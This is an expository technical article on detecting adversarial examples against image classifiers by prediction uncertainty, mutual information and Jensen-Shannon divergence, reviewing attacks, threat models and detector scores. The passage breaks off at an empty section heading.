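# Detecting adversarial examples by prediction uncertainty and Jensen-Shannon divergence

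## Adversarial inputs and how a detector works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually by a small amount, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, a faint pattern of pixel changes makes a network classify a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, though people still see a panda. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding them for every network they studied.

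Defenders have since tried two approaches. One is to train a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, which is hard. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way that was among the most robust of its day, but it classified only 46% of images correctly under the paper's strongest attack. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. The other two standard test sets are MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and the much larger ImageNet. The second approach is to add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, without correcting the network's mistakes. One family of detectors uses the network's own output probabilities.

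### Logits and the softmax

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. Logits can be of any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose a network that tells cats, dogs and foxes apart gives an image the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by the sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These probabilities are the output distribution, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one, here "cat". The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits leaves them unchanged. Raising only the first logit from 4 to 10 widens its lead over the second from 2 to 8 and lifts the probability of "cat" to 0.9995.

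An attacker wants a different logit to be the largest. If a small change to the image moves the logits to 2.5, 3.5 and 1, the distribution becomes 0.25, 0.69 and 0.06 and the label flips to "dog". The network is now less confident in its wrong answer than it was in the right one, and a detector might pick up that difference. But the attacker could avoid this by raising the "dog" logit further.

### What counts as a small change

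*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input that the model misclassifies but that a person cannot tell apart from a clean example the model classifies correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses almost the same definition, with a small distance between the two inputs as a mathematical proxy for what a person cannot distinguish.

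That distance is the size of the perturbation, meaning the altered input minus the clean one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three measures in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the difference.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

A perturbation is norm-bounded if its size under the chosen measure is at most a fixed budget ε. With L∞ and a budget of 8/255, for example, each pixel's brightness may change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly.

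The direction of a perturbation affects a classifier far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Perturbations optimised against a particular classifier had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear model. This model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n values by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total rises by ε times n times the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With shifts of 0.01 and weights that average 0.01 in size, the total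 rises by about 15, far more than the lead of 2 that "cat" had in the example above. Random noise of the same size moves the total much less because its contributions mostly cancel.

### The attacks that experiments use

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from this argument. FGSM computes how the loss (the network's training error on the true label) depends on each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε, in a single step, in the direction that increases the loss.

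$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x, y)\bigr)$$

The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues repeats this move in small steps, clipping the image after each one to keep every pixel within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues used it, takes the same kind of steps but starts at a random point inside the permitted region. An attacker can restart it from as many points as the available computing power allows. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Papernot and colleagues, works under L0. It repeatedly changes the pixels that most favour the wrong class, until the label changes or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

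Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network choose a target class t. In its L2 version it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa\Bigr)$$

where Z stands for the logits of the altered image and c balances the two terms. The inner difference is negative once the target's logit leads all others, and the setting κ, the confidence, fixes how large a lead the attack goes on trying to gain. At κ = 0 a bare lead will do. The resulting examples generally lie close to the decision boundary, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes, and high-confidence ones generally lie further away.

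This setting is decisive for a detector that looks for uncertainty. When the top two logits are nearly equal, so are their probabilities, and the classifier is about as unsure as it can be between those two classes. In a three-class problem, if the wrong class's logit leads the others by at least 5, its probability is at least 0.98. A larger lead usually requires a larger perturbation.

Cruder attacks can also produce confident mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, against a maxout network (an early type of neural network) trained on MNIST. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A simpler softmax classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The same attack at the same strength can therefore leave one model much less confident in its mistakes than another.

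Attacks also fail on some images. When Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM with the smallest perturbation budget they tried, it only halved the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier. They called every image produced by an attack "adversarial", whether or not it fooled the model. Detection rates therefore depend on whether the experimenters kept failed attempts in the test set. Failed attempts may be easier or harder to detect than successful ones, and missing one does not let a classification error through.

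### Score, threshold and error rates

A detector of this kind has two parts, a score s(x) and a threshold τ. The score is a number computed from the input x, and it is higher when the input looks more suspicious. The detector flags the input if s(x) exceeds τ. The difficult part is designing the score, because setting the threshold is routine and requires no adversarial examples.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) shows the usual procedure for setting a detector's threshold. The defender first chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs the detector may wrongly flag. The detector then scores a set of clean inputs not used in its training, and the defender sets the threshold τ as low as that rate permits. With 1,000 clean images and a tolerance of 5%, the defender sets τ so that 50 scores lie above it.

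The procedure controls the false-positive rate but not the true-positive rate, which is the share of adversarial examples that score above τ. Even the false-positive rate holds only while the clean inputs in use resemble those in the validation set, so it may drift if the camera or the lighting changes.

A detector's true-positive and false-positive rates are useful only together, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested two detectors that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, they found a true-positive rate of 70% with a false-positive rate of 40%. They counted that as a failure, although the detectors' designers had claimed success only on simpler data. Even a much lower false-positive rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial,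 a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% raises about 51 alarms per 1,000 inputs, of which fewer than one on average is real.

To compare scores without choosing a single threshold, researchers lower τ from its highest value to its lowest and plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each value. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. For example, if the clean scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and the adversarial scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the adversarial example scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

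An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the score tends to be higher for clean inputs than for adversarial ones. If the score is the model's uncertainty and the AUC is 0.3, then in 70% of pairs the model's uncertainty was lower for the adversarial example than for the clean input. Reversing the sign of the score would turn 0.3 into 0.7, but the defender would have to know beforehand that the attack requires it, and an attacker who can set κ can influence whether it does. The AUC also averages over the whole curve, including false-positive rates too high for practical use, so two detectors with equal AUCs can have very different detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1% or 5%.

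### What the attacker knows

All these rates describe how a detector performs against a particular set of attacks, and they mean little without a description of what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three cases of attacker knowledge.

An oblivious attacker, also called a zero-knowledge adversary, attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. Most papers that propose a detector first test it against this attacker. This is the easiest test for the defender, so a detector that fails it will also fail harder ones.

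A grey-box attacker knows the detection method and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. Such an attacker can train a substitute in the same way, attack the substitute, and hope that the resulting examples also work on the original. Adversarial examples often carry over between models. When Szegedy and colleagues tried examples made for one MNIST classifier on other classifiers, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%. Meng proposes to make the transfer harder by training many versions of the defence and picking one at random at run time.

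An adaptive attacker with full knowledge, or white-box attacker, has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. This attacker writes a new loss function that is low when an input both fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score below the threshold, then runs gradient descent on it as before. Carlini and Wagner stress that the choice of loss is critical, because the obvious one often makes a weak defence look strong. A failed white-box attack is therefore better evidence for a defence when more effort went into the attack.

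Papers use the term "black box" differently. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an attacker who sees only the target model's outputs. Meng uses it for an attacker who has all of the classifier's parameters and lacks only those of the defence. Carlini and Wagner would call this attacker a zero-knowledge adversary, so a good result against "black-box attacks" in Meng's sense is a result against that kind of adversary.

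### Two signals in the output distribution

*Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a detector whose designers claim that a model is more uncertain about adversarial examples than about clean inputs. The detector uses a Bayesian neural network, which yields a range of plausible predictions instead of a single one, and flags inputs on which the network's uncertainty is high. Recent work still builds on this idea. *AEGIS* (2026), a detection pipeline for vision sensors, reports higher entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, for all five kinds of attack it tested than for clean images. However, its classifier was specially trained to express uncertainty, so the result may not hold for an ordinary softmax output. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) measures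 an entropy score while a sliding window covers one part of the image after another, and flags images whose score exceeds a preset threshold.

The second idea is to obtain two predictions that should agree and measure how much they differ. In MagNet, the example that Yuan and colleagues give, the first prediction is for the input itself and the second is for a copy that has passed through an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce clean images from a simplified internal representation. A clean image should come through nearly unchanged and keep its output distribution, whereas an adversarial image may lose part of its perturbation and no longer get the wrong label. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two output distributions is zero when they are identical and grows, up to a fixed limit, as they become more different. It can be very large even when both predictions have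 almost no uncertainty, for example when the model assigns 99% probability to "dog" before the autoencoder and 99% to "cat" after it.

Both signals rest on the assumption that natural inputs lie on or near a thin region of input space, called the data manifold, and that adversarial examples lie off it. Meng states this assumption explicitly, and *USAD* (2026), a recent statistical detection method, still uses it. The model has had no training data away from the manifold, so its predictions there should be less certain and less stable.

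## Entropy, mutual information and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Information theory supplies a score for each of these signals, uncertainty and disagreement between predictions, and the two scores are closely related.

### Entropy

Let p(y) be the probability that a classifier assigns to class y, with K classes in all. The Shannon entropy of this output distribution is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{y=1}^{K} p(y)\,\log p(y)$$

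where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity −log p(y) measures how surprising class y would be, and entropy is the average surprise. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one bit equal to 0.693 nats. All figures below are in nats.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. For the cat picture with logits 4, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.52, against a maximum of log 3, or 1.10. The attack that moved the logits to 2.5, 3.5 and 1 raised it to 0.77, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would have caught it. If the attacker had raised the "dog" logit to 10 instead of 3.5, the entropy would have dropped to 0.006.

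### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, distinguish two possible causes of high entropy. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness or ambiguity in the data. For example, the best possible prediction for a fair coin is 50% heads, however many tosses the model has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The training data leave the model's weights poorly determined, and more data could reduce this uncertainty.

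A detector needs to measure epistemic uncertainty, which should rise if adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. The entropy of a single prediction does not distinguish this from ambiguity in the input. An unmanipulated handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 also has high entropy, and flagging it would be a false alarm.

Separating them takes several versions of the model, all plausible given the training data. Researchers obtain these by running one network repeatedly with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) or by training several networks independently. Suppose there are T versions, and let p_t(y) be the probability that version t assigns to class y for a given input x. The mean prediction is

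$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y)$$

Three quantities follow from it:

- Predictive entropy, H(p̄), is the entropy of the mean prediction and stands for total uncertainty.
- Expected entropy is the average of the versions' own entropies and stands for aleatoric uncertainty.
- Mutual information is the difference between them and stands for epistemic uncertainty.

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

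The entropy is split this way because choosing one version removes all doubt about the weights, so any remaining entropy must come from the data. The rest of the total comes from not knowing which version is right. Smith and Gal describe mutual information as how much a learner would find out about the weights if told the true label of x. If all versions make the same prediction, the label doesn't help distinguish between them and the gain is zero. A single fixed network therefore always has a mutual information of zero. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still presents this decomposition as standard.

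The mutual information is defined as an average over every set of weights that the training data allow, and T versions only estimate it. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that ensembles of separately trained networks usually have only five to ten members because each takes a lot of computation to train. Such a small set can miss regions of plausible predictions, which distorts the epistemic estimate in particular. The estimate also tends to be too low, because averaging only a few predictions leaves out some of the spread.

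### Divergence between distributions

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between P and Q is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The proof uses the inequality log z ≤ z − 1. Setting z = Q(y)/P(y) and averaging over P shows that the negative of the KL divergence is at most the sum of Q(y) − P(y), which cannot be positive because both distributions sum to 1.

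The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares P and Q with their mean, M = (P + Q)/2, instead of with each other:

$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Meng used this form in MagNet. The definition extends to any number of distributions, and the generalised JSD of T predictions is their average KL divergence from the mean p̄.

### The identity that joins the two signals

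Writing out the generalised JSD and splitting the logarithm of the ratio gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{y} p_t(y)\log\frac{p_t(y)}{\bar p(y)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{y} p_t(y)\log p_t(y) \;-\; \sum_{y}\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t(y)\Bigr)\log \bar p(y)$$

The first term on the right is minus the average entropy of the T predictions. In the second term, the bracket is p̄(y), so the term as a whole, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the mean prediction. Therefore

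$$JSD(p_1,\dots,p_T) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information estimated from T versions. Wimmer and colleagues therefore call the epistemic uncertainty of a finite ensemble its Jensen-Shannon divergence. The identity holds for any set of equally weighted distributions. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how much independently trained networks disagree, and *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) applies it in astronomy.

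Suppose someone picks one of the T predictions at random and draws a class from it. By the identity, JSD is the average amount of information that the class carries about which prediction it came from.

A dropout detector and MagNet's divergence detector therefore calculate the same quantity from different sets of predictions. The dropout detector uses the predictions of T versions of a network on one input, so its score reflects uncertainty about the weights. MagNet uses a single network's predictions on an image and its autoencoded copy, so its score reflects how much the autoencoder changes the prediction.

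### A two-class example

The table shows three pairs of predictions over two classes.

| Predictions | Mean entropy | Entropy of the mean | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are each fairly confident but disagree. Predictive entropy and JSD are both high, so either score can detect an adversarial example that produces such a pair. Two predictions of (0.5, 0.5) agree but are uncertain, as expected for an ambiguous input. Predictive entropy is as high as for the first pair, so a detector that uses it would flag both inputs, but JSD is zero. Two predictions of (0.99, 0.01) give low values on both scores. Most clean inputs should produce such predictions, but so does an adversarial example that makes both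 predictions confident in the same wrong class.

A simpler measure of disagreement counts how often the predicted labels differ. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) defines the variation ratio as the share of T dropout runs whose label is not the most common one. A variant counts the runs whose label differs from that of the original network without dropout. Both measures ignore changes in the predicted probabilities that leave the top class the same. For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the variation ratio is zero, but the JSD is 0.063.

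### Doubts about mutual information as a measure of ignorance

JSD measures disagreement by definition, but whether disagreement measures lack of knowledge is disputed. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing, and that mutual information isn't. In a two-class problem, they represent complete ignorance by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, which gives a mutual information of only 0.193. The maximum, 0.693, occurs when half the versions are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, even though such a learner has ruled out every probability in between. Used as a detection score, mutual information therefore gives a higher score to an input on which the versions confidently disagree than to one about which the model knows nothing.

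Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that mutual information also conflicts with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. In one example, every training input is of one type and its label is a coin flip. Inputs of a second type never occur in training, and a hidden bit fixes their label. The mutual information for the second type stays at log 2 however much data the learner collects from the same source, but a single labelled example of that type would reduce it to zero. If adversarial examples lie off the manifold, they resemble the second type, and collecting more clean images need not reduce their mutual information. This persistent uncertainty would help a detector, provided that the model versions disagreed on adversarial examples.

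Young also gives reasons to doubt that they will. When training drives all networks towards the same predictor, their disagreement falls to zero even though real uncertainty remains. When the networks instead fit one fixed dataset exactly, which is closer to how people train ensembles, the disagreement in Young's model is left over from the random starting weights. A training setting determines its size. Young lists adversarial-example detection among the uses that rely on this disagreement. The proofs cover idealised cases, so they do not show how well such detection works in an ordinary image classifier.

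Hülskamp and colleagues give a more general result. They split the average error of several predictors, measured as KL divergence from the correct distribution, into the error of their mean prediction and a remainder that is zero when they all agree. Disagreement can give information only about the remainder. If an adversarial example misleads every version in the same way, all the error is in the mean prediction, and JSD cannot detect it.

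### Why a confident prediction lowers both scores

The JSD of two distributions is at most log 2. M(y) is the average of P(y) and Q(y), so it is at least half of P(y), and the ratio P(y)/M(y) is at most 2. The KL divergence of P from M is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it cannot exceed log 2. The same holds for Q, and so for JSD, which is the average of the two divergences. JSD reaches log 2 only if no class has positive probability under both P and Q. For T distributions, the same argument gives a limit of log T.

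Mutual information has another limit. Each entropy H(p_t) is zero or positive, because no probability exceeds 1. Mutual information equals predictive entropy minus an average of such entropies, so

$$0 \le I \le H(\bar p) \le \log K$$

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the mean prediction, so it must be small when the mean prediction is confident. If the mean prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 0.99, predictive entropy is 0.056, which limits mutual information to 8% of its maximum. At 0.999, predictive entropy is 0.008. Additional classes raise the limit only slightly. With 1,000 classes and a mean prediction of 0.99 for one of them, predictive entropy is at most 0.125, out of a possible 6.9.

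This calculation doesn't use the true label, so the upper bound on mutual information is the same whether the confident prediction is right or wrong. Smith and Gal point out that this helps the attacker, because an attack that maximises the probability of a wrong class also lowers the entropy, and therefore the bound. In their test on photographs of cats and dogs, the entropy was often lower for adversarial examples than for clean images.

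However, the ceiling depends on the mean prediction, not on any single version's. For 20 versions to give a class an average probability of 0.99, their shortfalls from 1 must add up to 0.2. One version could give the class 0.8 if all the others gave it 1, but an attack that fools only half of them cannot produce such an average. An oblivious attacker who optimises against one fixed network therefore has no guarantee of lowering the score.

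In MagNet, the relevant mean is the average of the predictions for the image and its autoencoder copy. For an adversarial image, this mean is confident only if the classifier gives the copy the same wrong label. Meng observed that when nearly all the softmax probability for an image is on one class, the same is usually true for the copy, which makes the JSD very small. MagNet counters this by dividing the logits by a temperature above 1, which flattens both distributions.

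### Variance as an approximation

Some dropout detectors use the variance of the softmax outputs instead of mutual information. Smith and Gal offered a possible explanation for why this simpler score had worked. They expand the logarithm around 1 and keep the first term, log p ≈ p − 1. Mutual information then becomes

$$I \approx \sum_{y}\Bigl[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t(y)\bigl(p_t(y)-1\bigr) - \bar p(y)\bigl(\bar p(y)-1\bigr)\Bigr] = \sum_{y}\Bigl[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t(y)^2 - \bar p(y)^2\Bigr]$$

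The linear terms cancel because the average of p_t(y) is p̄(y). This leaves the variance of the probability of class y across the versions in the bracket. Detectors usually average this over the classes instead of summing it, which divides every score by K and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each class probability has a variance of 0.16, and their sum, 0.32, is close to the mutual information of 0.368. For (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), both scores are 0.005. The approximation is much worse when all versions are confident. For (0.99, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.03), the variances add up to 0.0002, while the mutual information is 0.0027, about 13 times as much. This happens because the expansion of the logarithm is accurate near p = 1 but not near zero. At p = 0.01, the logarithm is −4.6, but the approximation gives −0.99. Variance therefore gives little weight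 to disagreement about unlikely classes, and it can rank inputs differently from mutual information.

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) arrives at the variance another way. It replaces −log p with 1 − p as the measure of surprise, which makes mutual information exactly equal to the sum of the variances. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) recommends variance as a measure in its own right. For each class, it splits the total, p̄(1 − p̄), into an aleatoric part, the average of p_t(1 − p_t), and an epistemic part, the variance of p_t. The paper says this split avoids the faults Wimmer and colleagues found in mutual information. It also cites a 2025 result in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty became nearly useless once the data contained substantial aleatoric uncertainty. A detector that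 works on clear digits might therefore do much worse on images that are often ambiguous.

### JSD compared with KL divergence and L1 distance

KL divergence and L1 distance can also measure the change between two predictions. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities and ranges from 0 to 2.

| P | Q | KL of P from Q | KL of Q from P | JSD | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
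| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.102 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | (0.899, 0.101) | 0.101 | 0.371 | 0.034 | 0.2 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0.637 | 1.96 |
| (0.999999, 0.000001) | (0.000001, 0.999999) | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.693 | 2.00 |

KL divergence is asymmetric, so the designer of a detector that uses it must decide whether the prediction for the original input comes first or second. For the predictions (0.999, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.101), one order gives more than three times the value of the other. L1 distance and equally weighted JSD do not depend on the order.

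KL divergence also has no upper limit. In both of the last two rows, the label flips with near certainty, but the KL divergence triples from one row to the next because the small probabilities are even smaller. If Q(y) is zero where P(y) is not, the KL divergence is infinite. A softmax probability is never exactly zero in theory, but a computer may round it to zero, and the program then needs a correction to produce a usable score. JSD avoids this problem because the mean M is positive wherever P or Q is.

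Like the JSD, L1 distance stays bounded as probabilities approach zero, but it depends only on how much the probabilities change, not on their starting values. A move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) and a move from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.899, 0.101) both have an L1 distance of 0.2. The JSD is almost seven times as large for the second move, which raises a class that the model had almost ruled out to a probability of about 10%. This sensitivity is useful if such shifts are rare on clean inputs, but it causes false alarms if they are common.

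Corander, Remes and Koski (2021), in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions*, set limits to how far the two scores can differ. Writing V for the L1 distance, the bounds for equal weights are

$$\frac{V^2}{8} \;\le\; JSD(P,Q) \;\le\; \frac{\log 2}{2}\,V$$

At V = 0.2, JSD must lie between 0.005 and 0.069, and it is 0.005 and 0.034 for the two moves just described. Near V = 2, JSD must be at least about 0.5. V and JSD are therefore both high for a complete change of label and both low for a negligible change, so the choice between them matters mainly for intermediate changes.

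## Uncertainty from a single prediction

The cheapest detectors run the classifier once, as it would run anyway, and compute a score from its output distribution p. Three scores are common:

- Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the predicted class. A low value is suspicious.
- Predictive entropy, H(p), is suspicious when it is high.
- KL divergence from the uniform distribution u, which gives every class the probability 1/K, is suspicious when it is low.

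Entropy and KL divergence from uniform contain the same information:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_y p(y)\log\bigl(K\,p(y)\bigr) = \log K - H(p)$$

They rank all inputs in the same order, so a detector gains nothing by computing both. Maximum probability can rank inputs differently once there are three classes. It is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 0.6 for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), so by this score the first prediction is more suspicious. Entropy gives the opposite order, with 0.69 for the first and 0.95 for the second. An attack that stops exactly on the boundary between two classes leaves a prediction like (0.5, 0.5, 0). With ten classes, the entropy of such an even split is only 30% of the maximum, so maximum probability may be the better score for catching these attacks.

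### Attacks that stop early

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, considered attacks that stop changing an image once the wrong class has a probability of about 50%. Classifiers usually give clean images a higher maximum probability than that, so a threshold on the softmax output often easily separates clean images from adversarial ones.

They then tested an attack that aims for a typical output distribution. On correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, they measured the mean and standard deviation, σ, of the output's KL divergence from uniform. The attack had up to 1,000 steps to produce an adversarial image whose KL divergence lay within a fixed distance of that mean. To keep it there, they added a penalty term to the loss, which grows without limit as the KL divergence approaches the edge of the permitted range.

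| Permitted distance from the mean | L2 size | L∞ size | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 0.081 | 100% |
| σ | 1.38 | 0.103 | 83% |
| σ/2 | 1.08 | 0.101 | 63% |
| σ/4 | 2.82 | 0.153 | 70% |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change with an L2 size of 0.43 typically shifts each value by about 2 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and a change with an L2 size of 2.82 shifts each by about 13. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that an adversarial image must lose quality to get a typical softmax distribution. They also concede that an attacker can already bypass the softmax detector.

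The experiment probably overstates how hard it is for an attacker to evade detection. Perturbation size does not rise steadily as the permitted range narrows, and the success rate rises again at σ/4, so some of the difficulty may come from the optimiser rather than the images. The permitted range also excluded images on which the network was unusually confident. A detector with a single threshold flags only low confidence, so it is easier to evade.

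### Why the stopping point decides the score

An attack that stops at the decision boundary leaves the two leading classes tied, but going a little further makes the classifier confident in the wrong class. In a two-class problem, a logit lead of g gives the winning class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−g)), so a lead of 2.2 evades a defender who flags every prediction with a probability below 0.9.

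The score therefore measures how close an image is to a decision boundary, not whether it has been manipulated, so a detector that uses it will miss an adversarial image far beyond the boundary. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because it fits the labels of the training images and does not specify the network's behaviour on other images.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction detects attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which is BIM with a running average of past gradients. To judge attack and detector together, they defined a joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the label and escape detection. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equals the share of clean images that the detector wrongly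 flags.

The detector caught FGSM, which takes a single step, but ten steps of BIM or MIM achieved a joint success rate above 90% even with small perturbations. A rate above 50% means that the AUC is below 0.5, so the network was generally less uncertain about the adversarial images than about the clean ones. This happened even though the attacker knew nothing about the detector, because repeated steps that increase the loss carried the images well past the decision boundary.

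Malinin and Gales suggest flagging inputs whose uncertainty is unusually high or low. This would catch attacks that overshoot the typical range, but not an attacker who aims for that range, as in the constrained experiment above.

### Prior Networks

Another reply is to train the network to be uncertain away from its data. A Prior Network, which Malinin and Gales introduced for this purpose, outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution instead of a single set of class probabilities. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over all possible output distributions π:

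$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi\,|\,\alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c \Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_c \pi_c^{\alpha_c-1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

Γ is the gamma function, and each class c has one positive parameter α_c. The sum of these parameters, α_0, is called the precision. The network's prediction is the mean of the distribution, which is α_c/α_0 for class c. A higher precision means the distribution clusters more tightly around that mean.

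A Prior Network computes the Dirichlet parameter α_c as the exponential of the logit for class c, so the mean of the distribution is the ordinary softmax output. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but multiplies the precision, the sum of the α_c, by about 22,000. The absolute size of the logits therefore measures how certain the network is about the class probabilities.

A single fixed network has a mutual information of zero, as the previous section explained. A Prior Network avoids this by producing a Dirichlet distribution over predictions in one run. Averaging over this distribution replaces averaging over model versions, and the mutual information has an exact formula. The table gives the three entropy measures for four cases with three classes.

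| Parameters α | Mean prediction | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (101, 1, 1) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.008 |
| (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.099 | 1.089 | 0.010 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (2, 1, 1) | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.040 | 0.833 | 0.206 |

The top row describes a familiar, clear input. With parameters of 34.3 each, the distribution is concentrated around equal class probabilities, as it should be for an ambiguous input. Parameters of 1 each give a flat distribution, which makes every set of class probabilities equally plausible and is appropriate for an unfamiliar input. Predictive entropy is the same in these two cases, but mutual information is 27 times as high for the flat distribution.

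In the 2018 experiment, the researchers trained the network to predict a sharp Dirichlet distribution for CIFAR-10 images and a flat one for images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. This lowered the peak joint success rate of BIM and MIM only to 80%, at a perturbation of 30 brightness steps. When the researchers added FGSM images to the data on which the network should be uncertain, the peak fell to 15%.

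### The reverse-KL target

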